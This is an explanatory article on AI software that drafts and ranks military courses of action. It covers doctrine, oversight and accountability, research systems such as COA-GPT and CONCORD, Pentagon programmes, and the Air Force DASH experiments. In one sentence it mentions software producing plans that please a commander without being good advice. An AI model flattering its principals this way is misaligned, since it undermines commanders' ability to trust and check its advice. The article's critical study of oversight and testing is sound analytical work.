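# Oversight and accountability of AI systems that generate courses of action for military commanders

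## Courses of action, decision support and the meaning of oversight

A course of action is a candidate plan for a military mission. It states who does what, where, when and with what means. Typically, staff officers draft several, and the commander picks one, changes it or tells the staff to start again. Some armed forces now do part of this work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that drafts, compares and ranks plans. The commander still decides, but may know little about where the options came from or what the software left out. This makes the long-standing questions of who checks a military plan and who answers for it if it fails more pressing.

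### How a staff makes a plan

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. The Army's December 2020 staff handbook, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, covers them in great detail. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat operations, still calls the method the primary planning process for division staffs.

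In an invented example, a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers gets an order to cross a river and hold the far bank so that the rest of its division can pass through. The attack starts in 36 hours.

The first step is receipt of the mission. The staff collects maps, orders and reports, and works out how much time it has. As a rule, the brigade may use only a third of that time, in this case twelve hours, because its battalions have to plan too.

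The second step is mission analysis, in which the staff establishes what the higher headquarters wants, which tasks the order implies but does not state (such as bringing bridging equipment forward), what assumptions the staff is making, and what the enemy is most likely to do. The commander then issues guidance, which can name courses of action for the staff to examine and rule out others, so the commander shapes the options before anyone drafts them.

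In step three the staff develops the courses of action. It sketches the ground and the enemy, settles which part of the operation will decide the outcome, and assigns units to that part first. The handbook supplies planning ratios for this: three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, two and a half to one for a hasty attack. The U.S. Army adds that such comparisons are "subjective at best", since morale, the quality of leaders and the state of the equipment are hard to gauge. Suppose that the brigade staff comes up with three plans:

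- Boats: infantry paddle across at a bend in the north at night, and engineers then build a floating bridge.
- Bridge: tanks rush the one road bridge and try to take it intact.
- Helicopters: infantry land behind the defenders while engineers bridge the river in the south.

### The five tests

A plan must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete before it deserves more of the staff's time. The US Army and the Sri Lanka Navy both apply these five tests, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives one-line versions of them.

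- Suitable: does the plan solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical? Shelling a village full of civilians to clear the road to the bridge fails here, however well it might work.
- Feasible: can the brigade do it with what it has? A plan that needs two floating bridges fails if the brigade has one. The helicopter plan passes only if the division lends the aircraft.
- Acceptable: is it worth the cost or risk? A crossing that succeeds but leaves the brigade too weak to hold the far bank is not.
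- Distinguishable: does it differ significantly from the other plans? Boats at the same bend an hour later is the same plan again.
- Complete: does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish? A plan that gets tanks over the river and has no means of getting fuel to them is not complete.

Some of these tests are easier to check than others. A computer can easily count bridges, but whether a riverbank is worth a certain number of deaths is a judgment, and so, often, is whether an attack is lawful. The fourth test matters because a commander who is given three near-copies of one plan has little real choice.

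### From war game to order

When the staff has briefed its plans, the commander can drop one, merge two, or reject them all, in which case the staff begins again. The remaining plans go into step four, the analysis, which is usually a war game. Officers play each plan against the enemy's likely moves in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. For example, the tanks drive for the bridge, the defender blows it up, and the brigade finds that its boats are fifteen kilometres back. The staff then moves the boats forward or adds a decision point to switch to the bend if the bridge is destroyed before the first company is over.

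For a moderately trained staff, the U.S. Army allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. Three turns on each of three plans would take 6 to 7.5 hours, more than half of all the time the brigade has.

In step five, the staff compares the plans by scoring them against criteria such as expected casualties or speed, and may weight some criteria more heavily than others. In the table below, higher scores are better, and the example scores were chosen so that the plans tie when all criteria have equal weight.

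| Plan | Casualties | Speed | Simplicity | Total, equal weights | Total, casualties doubled | Total, speed doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Bridge | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Helicopters | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The helicopter plan ranks first if the weight on casualties is doubled, the bridge if speed is doubled, and the boats if simplicity is doubled. When the scores are this close, whoever sets the weights picks the plan. This is why Army doctrine has the staff propose its criteria and weights during mission analysis, before there are any plans to favour, and has the commander approve them. The same care is needed when software ranks the plans, and its weights may be much harder to find.

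A ranking also only compares plans with each other, so the best of three bad plans still comes first. The handbook addresses this with a benchmark, a fixed standard for each criterion. In its example, fewer than 136 casualties counts as an advantage and more than 136 as a disadvantage.

None of this helps if the numbers are bad. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses the Vietnam War as a warning. Territory was a poor measure of progress, so the Pentagon counted enemy dead instead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the total revealed little about the enemy's will to keep fighting. In a later study of American commanders in that war, only 2 percent considered the body count an effective measure.

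In step six the commander chooses a course of action. In step seven the staff turns it into an order, which sets out the situation, the mission, the commander's intent and the tasks of each unit.

Real staffs often cannot do all of this. A division's planning cell has nine authorised posts. Harrell estimates that a properly manned cell needs about two days to go through the steps, and considers it unrealistic to do the whole process every day, especially for several courses of action. Army trainers who watch division staffs in exercises typically see plans go from development straight to targeting, without a war game. Doctrine lets a commander who is very short of time order a single course of action. The case for software starts from this shortage of time and people. If a machine can draft and test plans in minutes, the staff may not have to skip steps, although drafting plans quickly does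 not ensure that they are good.

### What counts as decision support

Decision support need not involve AI. In the Army handbook, a decision support matrix is a table that pairs conditions with responses, such as committing the reserve if the enemy breaks past a certain line and 1st Battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power. Computerised decision support has also existed for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes older programs that follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input, such as programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems rely on statistical patterns that algorithms extract from large datasets, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output.

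An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information and recommend actions to the person who makes the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, and they point to cases where the software seems to weaken the human role instead. They keep the term because it is widely used. It is best read as describing the software's purpose.

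Option generation is the part of decision support that produces and ranks courses of action. It differs from other military uses of AI that often accompany it, sometimes in the same product. One such product is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that US commands use to combine data, develop targets and plan strikes. In the river example, object detection labels a shape in a drone picture as a tank. An intelligence summary condenses forty patrol reports into a paragraph that describes the northern defences as thin. Option generation proposes sending 2nd Battalion across at the northern bend at three in the morning, and ranks that plan above two others.

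The difference affects how well people can check each output. A second drone can confirm the tank, and an officer can reread the patrol reports. The claim that the northern crossing is the best plan can't be checked this way, because the brigade will carry out only one plan and nobody will see how the others would have gone. Errors in one output can also cause errors in the next. If the "tank" is a tractor, the summary may be wrong, and then the ranking may be too.

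Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as the speed of the current or the load a floating bridge can bear, from predictions about how people will act. CSET argues that there are neither accurate models nor directly observed data for predicting human decisions, such as whether the officer guarding the road bridge will blow it up at the first shot or wait for orders. Some uncertainty about an enemy will therefore remain however good the software gets.

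Planning software does not have to generate courses of action. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes Joint Planning Services, a web application that keeps planning work in one place and lets planners draw map overlays and create the courses of action themselves.

Once a person has activated them, autonomous weapons select targets and apply force without further human intervention. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems. A course of action, by contrast, is advice that is carried out only if a person orders it. That difference is real, but it is smaller if the person nearly always approves the advice.

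### Oversight and accountability

Oversight means that someone with the power to intervene checks and corrects a system or its users before, during or after use. Several of the safeguards CSET recommends fit this description. Commanders would decide in advance when and where their units may use a system, operators would train and qualify on it, units would recertify regularly, and a designated officer would record failures and user mistakes. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other.

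A brigade can have oversight of its planning software without accountability for it. Suppose a team of testers sits with the brigade staff, checks the software every day and can switch it off. One night the software uses a year-old map and gives its top ranking to a course of action that relies on the road bridge. Oversight fails because the testers miss the error, and forty soldiers die. The company that built the software blames the map, and the testers blame the company. There is no accountability because no rule settles which of them has to explain.

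In a second version of this case, there are no testers. Nobody has tried the software on river crossings or kept a record of the plans it discarded. The commander reads a ranked list for two minutes and signs. The crossing fails and the army removes the commander. This time somebody has answered for the decision, but nobody was in a position to catch the error, and a neighbouring brigade will use the same software the next day.

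Discussions of human control often focus on whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve before the system can act. A person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. With decision support the commander is in the loop by design, but the commander's approval does not cover everything the system does. For example, a program may sift dozens of candidate plans and display three, and the commander then approves one without anyone having approved how the program chose those three.

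In the United States the work of checking and answering falls to several bodies:

- The chain of command is the line of superiors from the president down to the unit, each of whom can give orders to the level below, overrule it and hold it to account.
- A military lawyer, or judge advocate, advises the commander on whether a plan or a strike is lawful, but the commander decides.
- The Pentagon's Inspector General audits, inspects and investigates the department from an independent office within it.
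- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress and recommends changes.
- The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes non-partisan analysis for members of Congress and their staff.
- The armed services committees of the House and the Senate question officials and draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law through which Congress sets defence policy.

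By the definition above, not all of these exercise oversight on their own. GAO can find a fault and recommend a remedy, but it cannot order the Pentagon to adopt one. The Congressional Research Service does not audit. Their influence depends largely on whether a committee, or someone in the chain of command, acts on what they write.

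## How software drafts and ranks courses of action

A planning program takes in an order, a map and a list of units, and produces a ranked list of plans. In the river example, the staff would enter the division's order, the positions of the brigade's battalions, what the staff knows about the enemy, and excerpts of doctrine on river crossings. The program drafts candidate plans and discards any that break a fixed limit, such as the number of floating bridges the brigade has. It runs the remaining plans against a simulated enemy, scores the outcomes and sorts the plans by score. The commander comments on the list, and the program revises it.

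Published designs rarely include every step. Some have no fixed limits, and some have no simulation. In Deep Green, the forerunner of the current systems, people still drew up most of the plans.

### Deep Green

In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked companies for proposals for Deep Green. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes the solicitation. The commander would sketch a plan on a screen and explain it aloud, and a component named Commander's Associate would turn the sketch into a brigade-level course of action. A second component, Blitzkrieg, would simulate many ways the battle could go. A third, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with reports from the field, drop those becoming improbable, and prompt the commander for more options where a likely future had too few.

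Here a person drafts the courses of action and the software tests them. DARPA chose this arrangement because "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." The agency still planned a few modest efforts to generate options automatically, starting with "clever mutations" of plans that people had drawn.

*A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation* (Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulation engine that the contractor SAIC was developing. The engine stores a plan as a chain of tasks, each with its resources, an estimated duration and a stopping condition, such as reaching a certain line or coming under fire. The simulation can branch when a task ends or an event occurs; for example, a company can go left or right at a road junction. Ten such junctions give 1,024 futures, so the engine uses most of its computing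 power on the likelier branches and cuts others short. When it cuts a branch, it records the situation and the reason for stopping. An inspector would want a record like this because it shows what the software left out as well as what it displayed.

### A language model prompted with doctrine

Large language models made it practical for the machine to write the first draft. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built a planner at the US Army Research Laboratory around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They did not retrain it. Everything specific to the task went into the prompt:

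- the mission, which was to cross a river from west to east over several bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map
- the terrain, as a short text with the names and coordinates of four bridges
- every unit on both sides, with its type and position
- a few sentences of doctrine, which list six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones

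The model had to command every friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything in the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. It also had to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that staffs apply. But the same model wrote both the plan and the explanation, and the only check before the simulation was a person's approval. The explanation may help a commander understand the plan, but it does not show that the plan passes those tests.

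The user sees the strategy's name, a short description and a map with arrows, and can ask for changes in ordinary language. In the experiments, Goecks and Waytowich gave the model the same two comments each time. In the first, they told it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. In the second, they told it to send only the scout unit to the northern bridge, split the other ground units into two groups, and move them towards the enemy's two artillery units. The second comment is close to being a plan itself, so the results with feedback partly reflect the skill of the person who wrote it.

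The test used a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

Researchers compared COA-GPT's results with those of a human expert, who played 15 games with mouse and keyboard, and of programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The strongest of those programs needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn it, while COA-GPT generated courses of action in seconds. Without human feedback, COA-GPT's text-only version scored higher on average than all the other programs. The best version with feedback scored 3.4 percent below the human expert.

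However, every version of COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because it gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the human and the other programs could adjust throughout the battle. This put COA-GPT at a disadvantage, but the scenario also helped it, because the enemy mostly stayed in fixed positions at the crossings and a fixed plan works best when the enemy does not adapt.

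The scoring can also favor a plan with heavier losses when many commanders would prefer the one with fewer. With equal numbers of crossings, a plan that loses six units and destroys ten earns 40 points, and a plan that loses one and destroys four earns 30.

COA-GPT is still an experimental testbed. In July 2026 the Army tried it at Fort Irwin, California, during its largest experimental exercise, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Leaders can now also direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Researchers can swap its components without rebuilding the system, so the 2024 scores do not show how the current version performs.

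The wording of the input can also bias the result. In a war game described in Small Wars Journal (2026), players loaded doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities into an AI model. For one course of action, they described every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to step in to keep the game realistic. If that holds more widely, a staff could unintentionally make its favourite plan look better by describing it at greater length.

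### A separate model for each planning stage

COA-GPT goes from the mission to the plan in one step. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (April 2026), Park, Shim and Kim instead propose a design that follows the stages of a staff's planning process, with a technique suited to each. The three work at South Korea's defence ministry, Inha University and the country's Agency for Defense Development.

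A language model extracts the stated and implied tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Simple rules are enough to mark out the area of operations and its main features. Image analysis then extracts roads, rivers and high ground from digital maps, and the system combines these layers with weather data in one map.

The system next maps the enemy's positions, starting from where each unit would be if it followed enemy doctrine. For instance, command posts would be on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery would be behind hills. The system fits this template to the real terrain and adds the units that drones or patrols have seen. A generative model then estimates where the unseen units are. The map shows confirmed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. A brigade commander could then see at a glance that, for example, most of the units shown in the apparently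 thin northern defences are estimates.

The system then drafts several plans the enemy might follow and picks the most likely one. It drafts friendly plans, plays each against that enemy plan, and compares them on probability of success, expected damage and the reliability of the estimates. Park and colleagues want the interface to justify each predicted outcome and to show the phase in which a plan gains or loses its advantage. They leave the final decision to the commander.

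Oversight is easier because an officer can inspect every intermediate product. If the program misreads the order, the officer can see the mistake in the list of tasks before it shapes any plan. Park and colleagues consider this the stage that needs the most precision, because errors there lead to flawed courses of action later.

The simulation stage has two weak points. The design tests each plan only against the most likely enemy plan, so a plan that does well may still do badly against a different one. Park and colleagues also suggest that the same AI model could draft the plans for both sides, once trained on enemy doctrine. That would save work, but any trick absent from the model's training would then be missing from both the enemy's plans and the brigade's precautions. The architecture is still a proposal and has not yet been validated in simulation.

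Some evidence suggests that dividing the work helps. *IFPV* (May 2026), a planning framework, uses separate AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf) to find routes, analyse the situation, write the plan and validate it, and then tests the plan against a simulated enemy. In simulation, it improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut the average cost of the operation by 41.7 percent compared with a language model that wrote the plan in a single step.

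### Limits that a plan may not break

In a pure scoring system, a fast enough plan can score well despite almost any weakness. Some requirements should not be traded away like this, so *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) separates limits from scores. Its November 2026 planner, CONCORD, designs air strikes. It receives 304 numbers describing the aircraft, the believed positions of the air defences, the targets and any closed airspace. It then makes six choices, such as which corridor to fly, which weapons to use, and whether to attack the air defences before or during the strike. The choices combine into 8,640 possible plans, and one of the options is to stand down.

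After each simulated mission the system computes a score:

Score = 0.40 × target value destroyed + 0.35 × crewed aircraft surviving − 0.10 × time under threat − 0.08 × expendable aircraft lost − 0.05 × fuel used + 0.02 if the weapons are released on time

Each quantity is a fraction between 0 and 1. Bagci and colleagues fixed the weights before the experiments and call them "a modeling choice." The score has no term for harm to civilians. In a mission with six crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by about 0.058 points. Destroying an extra 15 percent of the target value offsets that loss, so a planner that followed the score alone would accept the trade.

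Bagci and colleagues add three limits to rule out such trades. At least 90 percent of the crewed aircraft must survive, which means all of them when there are four or six. Each aircraft that returns must have at least 15 percent of its fuel left. None may enter closed airspace.

They then trained each of seven versions of the planner three times, on 8,000 simulated missions per run, and tested them in five scenarios. The version that learned from the score alone broke a limit in 1,325 of its test missions (44 percent), and 1,000 of those involved flights through closed airspace. The score did not penalise these flights, and their routes happened to score slightly better, so a commander who saw only the score would have had no warning.

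Limits on a plan can be hard to state. Software can check before takeoff whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, because that is a matter of geometry, but it can only estimate the probability that an aircraft will be shot down. Suppose the commander accepts a 5 percent chance of breaking a limit, and a plan never breaks it over flat country but breaks it on 10 percent of missions in the mountains. If half of all missions are in the mountains, the average is exactly 5 percent and the plan passes, even though crews in the mountains face twice the risk the commander accepted.

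In the tests, one version broke limits in 3.4 percent of its missions overall, but in 17 percent of those in one scenario. Bagci and colleagues conclude that a planning tool should show the risk for each scenario separately, since the average can be much lower than the risk in the scenario a commander is about to fly.

Their own method, HardNet-PPO, lets the planner choose only plans that a learned risk model rates as safe enough. It broke limits in 16 of 3,000 test missions, or 0.5 percent, and in no more than 2.5 percent of missions in any scenario. The restriction also made it cautious. In four of the 15 combinations of scenario and training run, it did not press the attack, even though another version had found a safe and effective plan for the same scenario. In a fifth, it recommended a plan that was perfectly safe but destroyed nothing.

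A recommendation to stand down can mean that no safe plan exists or that the software has not found one yet. It takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan breaks limits at most 5 percent of the time. Software that avoids every risky option may never run that many trials.

The tests also suggest a risk in the usual practice of giving a commander several options. One of the other versions broke limits in 12 of 3,000 missions when it flew its top recommendation. When the researchers drew plans at random from its range of candidate plans, as a tool might do to offer alternatives, the number rose to 174. A commander who rejects the top plan and picks another from the list may be choosing a much riskier one, and should be able to see that risk next to each option.

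The difference between a limit and a weight would carry over to real strikes, but the percentages would not, because all of this took place in one commercial war-gaming simulator with fictional opponents.

### Who sets the weights

The weights can decide the ranking even among plans that respect every limit, just as they can when a staff scores its plans by hand. Suppose a program scores the brigade's three plans from 0 to 10 on speed, friendly losses and risk to civilians, with higher scores better. The bridge plan is fast but goes through a town. The boat plan is slow and lands troops in empty fields. One staff gives speed a weight of 0.6, friendly losses 0.3 and civilian risk 0.1, while another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

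| Plan | Speed | Losses | Civilian risk | Total, speed weighted most | Total, civilian risk weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Bridge | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Helicopters | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

With the first staff's weights, the bridge plan scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8 and ranks first. The second staff's weights reverse the whole order, so whoever sets the weights makes part of the decision. If the weight on losses stays at 0.3, the bridge ranks first when the weight on speed is above 0.5, the boats when it is below about 0.31, and the helicopters in between.

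Like the weights, the formula that converts expected deaths into a score can change the ranking. Suppose the program expects one civilian death for the boats, eight for the bridge and five for the helicopters, and the civilian score is ten minus that number. A developer who had larger operations in mind might instead subtract one point for every ten deaths. The three plans would then have nearly equal civilian scores of 9.9, 9.2 and 9.5. With the second staff's weights, the helicopters would rank first with 8.05, ahead of the bridge with 7.60 and the boats with 7.05. The boats would drop from first to last, although the screen would still show civilian risk as half of the total score.

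In the Army's practice, the commander approves the weights in advance. Software fits this practice only if it shows the commander the weights and the scales, and lets the commander change them before it ranks the courses of action. In COA-GPT and CONCORD, the researchers chose these numbers, which is reasonable in an experiment. In a product that commanders use, the vendor or a programme office might choose them, and the commander might never learn what they are.

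### What US commands use and what the Pentagon has announced

Less public information is available about systems outside the laboratory, and it is easy to misread because "option" can mean either a course of action or a target to strike.

Thunderforge is the clearest public case of software generating options for senior US commanders. It is a programme of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists it as a March 2025 pilot by Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for war games, generating courses of action and theatre-level planning at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The paper also lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for uses that include generating courses of action.

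By October 2026 Thunderforge was in use at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that also promotes a Scale AI e-book. It reports that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that took specialists weeks, and that in an independent test planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster with no loss of quality. The summary does not name the testers, and Scale AI has an interest in favorable results. Mission analysis comes before anyone drafts a course of action, so the test does not show how good the software's plans are.

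The Maven Smart System is in much wider use, but its best-known results concern targeting. CSET reported in 2024 that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, with Maven and about 20 people, could match the targeting work of a cell of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The corps did this in exercises, whereas the larger cell was fighting a war, so the comparison is not a reliable measure of how much staff work the software saves. It also doesn't show that Maven can draft a sound plan for a brigade. Park and colleagues, citing press coverage of the 2026 campaign in Iran, write that Anthropic's language model Claude is used in Maven to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets, which is also target development.

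In 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a programme of record, which would give it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

Agent Network is newer, and most of what is public about it comes from announcements. It began as one of seven priority projects in the AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since 2025. The strategy describes it in one sentence, as a project to develop and experiment with AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, so the project covers both courses of action and targets. Each of the seven projects had six months to give a first demonstration with its intended users.

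The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, as MeriTalk reported. The programme is led by the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. According to Defense One (2026), the tools will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and commanders stay in charge of every decision. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes continue.

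The January strategy also affects how much checking these systems will get. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires the Pentagon to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The CDAO must report how fast the projects deploy.

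The strategy also calls for the newest commercial AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A newer model will usually write better plans than an older one, and COA-GPT's 2023 model would be a poor choice today. But a test of a planning tool covers only the model and prompts used. If the model changes every few months, testers have to repeat their work each time, or commanders will be relying on test results from a system they no longer have.

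## What tests show about the quality of machine-made options

A course of action can be good in some ways and not in others. Staffs already use five tests to check, among other things, whether a plan is feasible, lawful and worth the likely losses and use of resources. A good plan should also be likely to succeed, hold up if the enemy does something unexpected, and match the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation has to achieve. Anyone who tests planning software has to choose which of these qualities to measure.

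### How to measure a good plan

Testers can check feasibility mostly by counting, as with the brigade's bridges. They can check legality only partly this way. They can count the plans that strike hospitals, but they cannot determine by counting whether a strike on a railway station would harm too many civilians for the military advantage it gains.

The tester needs a simulation to measure the expected result, and the measurement is only as good as the simulation. A commander may not be able to repeat the calculation in the field. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) notes that current command platforms have no integrated simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations.

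Testing whether a plan is robust to unexpected enemy action takes more than one simulation. Suppose a plan to rush a road bridge has an 80 percent chance of success if the enemy leaves the bridge standing and a 10 percent chance if the enemy blows it up. A plan to cross by boat has a 60 percent chance either way. If p is the probability that the enemy destroys the bridge, the bridge plan succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.7p, which is better than 0.6 only if p is below about 0.29. Software that estimates p at 0.2 therefore ranks the bridge plan first, and software that estimates it at 0.4 ranks the boat plan first. Nobody can say which estimate is right, but the boat plan is more robust because its worst-case chance of success is 60 percent, compared with 10 percent for the bridge plan.

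*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a way to test a friendly plan against enemy responses generated by software. The plan stays fixed in each of 50 scenarios, which include strikes on air defences and a humanitarian evacuation. One version uses a single random response. Another draws eight and keeps the one that scores highest, which makes the test harder for the friendly plan. The scoring rubric and war game are deliberately simple, so the method is better suited to finding weak plans than to predicting battles.

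Testers can measure how well each plan matches the commander's intent by asking the commander, or by asking officers to rate the plan against the written statement of that intent. But software can produce plans that please a commander without being good advice.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some of the few direct comparisons between planning software and human staff. They come from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Military battle managers then solve simulated problems with and without the tools.

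The first experiment, in April 2025, covered how battle managers decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable when they find something, from attacking it to rescuing it. Four companies and one military team took part. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official results. Decisions took a seventh of the time, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". The battle managers always worked without the tools first, then used them on similar problems, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

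In the second experiment, in July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. However, one tool's recommendations were about 70 percent valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

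Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the experiments, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to generate ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to generate three, but that the machine's "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, in which the software picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud and bad weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he called the errors subtle rather than blatant. Subtle errors are worse for oversight because only someone who knows the weapon well is likely to notice them.

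These results show why neither speed nor the number of options measures quality. If an officer needs two minutes to check an option, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the people in the experiment needed to write three of their own. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, which would take ten hours to check. In practice nobody would read them all, and the tools did rank their recommendations, so the quality of the first few options matters far more than the quality of the whole list.

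Even the size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The times the general gave imply a speed-up of 120-fold for a whole list of options and 400-fold for a single option.

### The 97 percent result

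The third experiment, in September 2025, came closest to full option generation. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

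Henley does not say who judged the plans, how they defined viability or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The number of plans is also missing, so 97 percent could mean 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000, which would be much stronger evidence.

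The comparison is between the best of seven teams' tools and the typical human result. The Air Force has not published the shares for the other tools or for the best human crew. Some of the gap probably comes from selecting the best tool after seeing the results, since even among equally good tools one will come first by luck.

In a follow-up interview with Breaking Defense, Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution. The organisers put the battle managers under time pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. Most of the participants knew air operations, and one junior airman had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, and people forgot parts of it while the software retained it all. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet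 and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use, which a brigade staff in combat might have nobody to do.

The experiment could also reveal little about the weather problem from the previous round because the simulation did not fully include weather. People announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but that term does not cover errors such as choosing the wrong sensor for a cloudy day.

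The share of plans that are viable is also a poor guide to what the commander gets. If each human plan has a 48 percent chance of being viable, independently of the others, a staff that writes three will have at least one viable plan in 1 − 0.52³, or 86 percent, of cases. That is enough if the staff can tell which plan is viable. A machine could offer ten viable plans that are all worse than one good human plan, because viability measures whether a plan can be carried out, not whether it would win, how many people would die or how it would fare against an enemy who reacts.

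The results support a narrower claim that, given clean data and an unfamiliar problem, software can produce usable first drafts much faster than people under pressure. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

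Later experiments have added little evidence about quality. In May 2026 a larger event joined the functions from the first three experiments into one chain, so an error in the first tool could pass through to the final plan. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the participants served as "expert evaluators" who tested the software's logic while its developers sat behind them. Because the participants helped to shape the software, they were not independent judges of it, though this is a good way to improve a tool. One captain said that in the second week a team could do five or six tasks in the time that one task had taken before. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the analysis was still under way.

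Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the next DASH, doesn't give the share of plans that were viable either. The Air Force intends to move to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more like the decisions real commanders make, and harder to mark as valid or invalid.

### Civilian targets in simulated air wars

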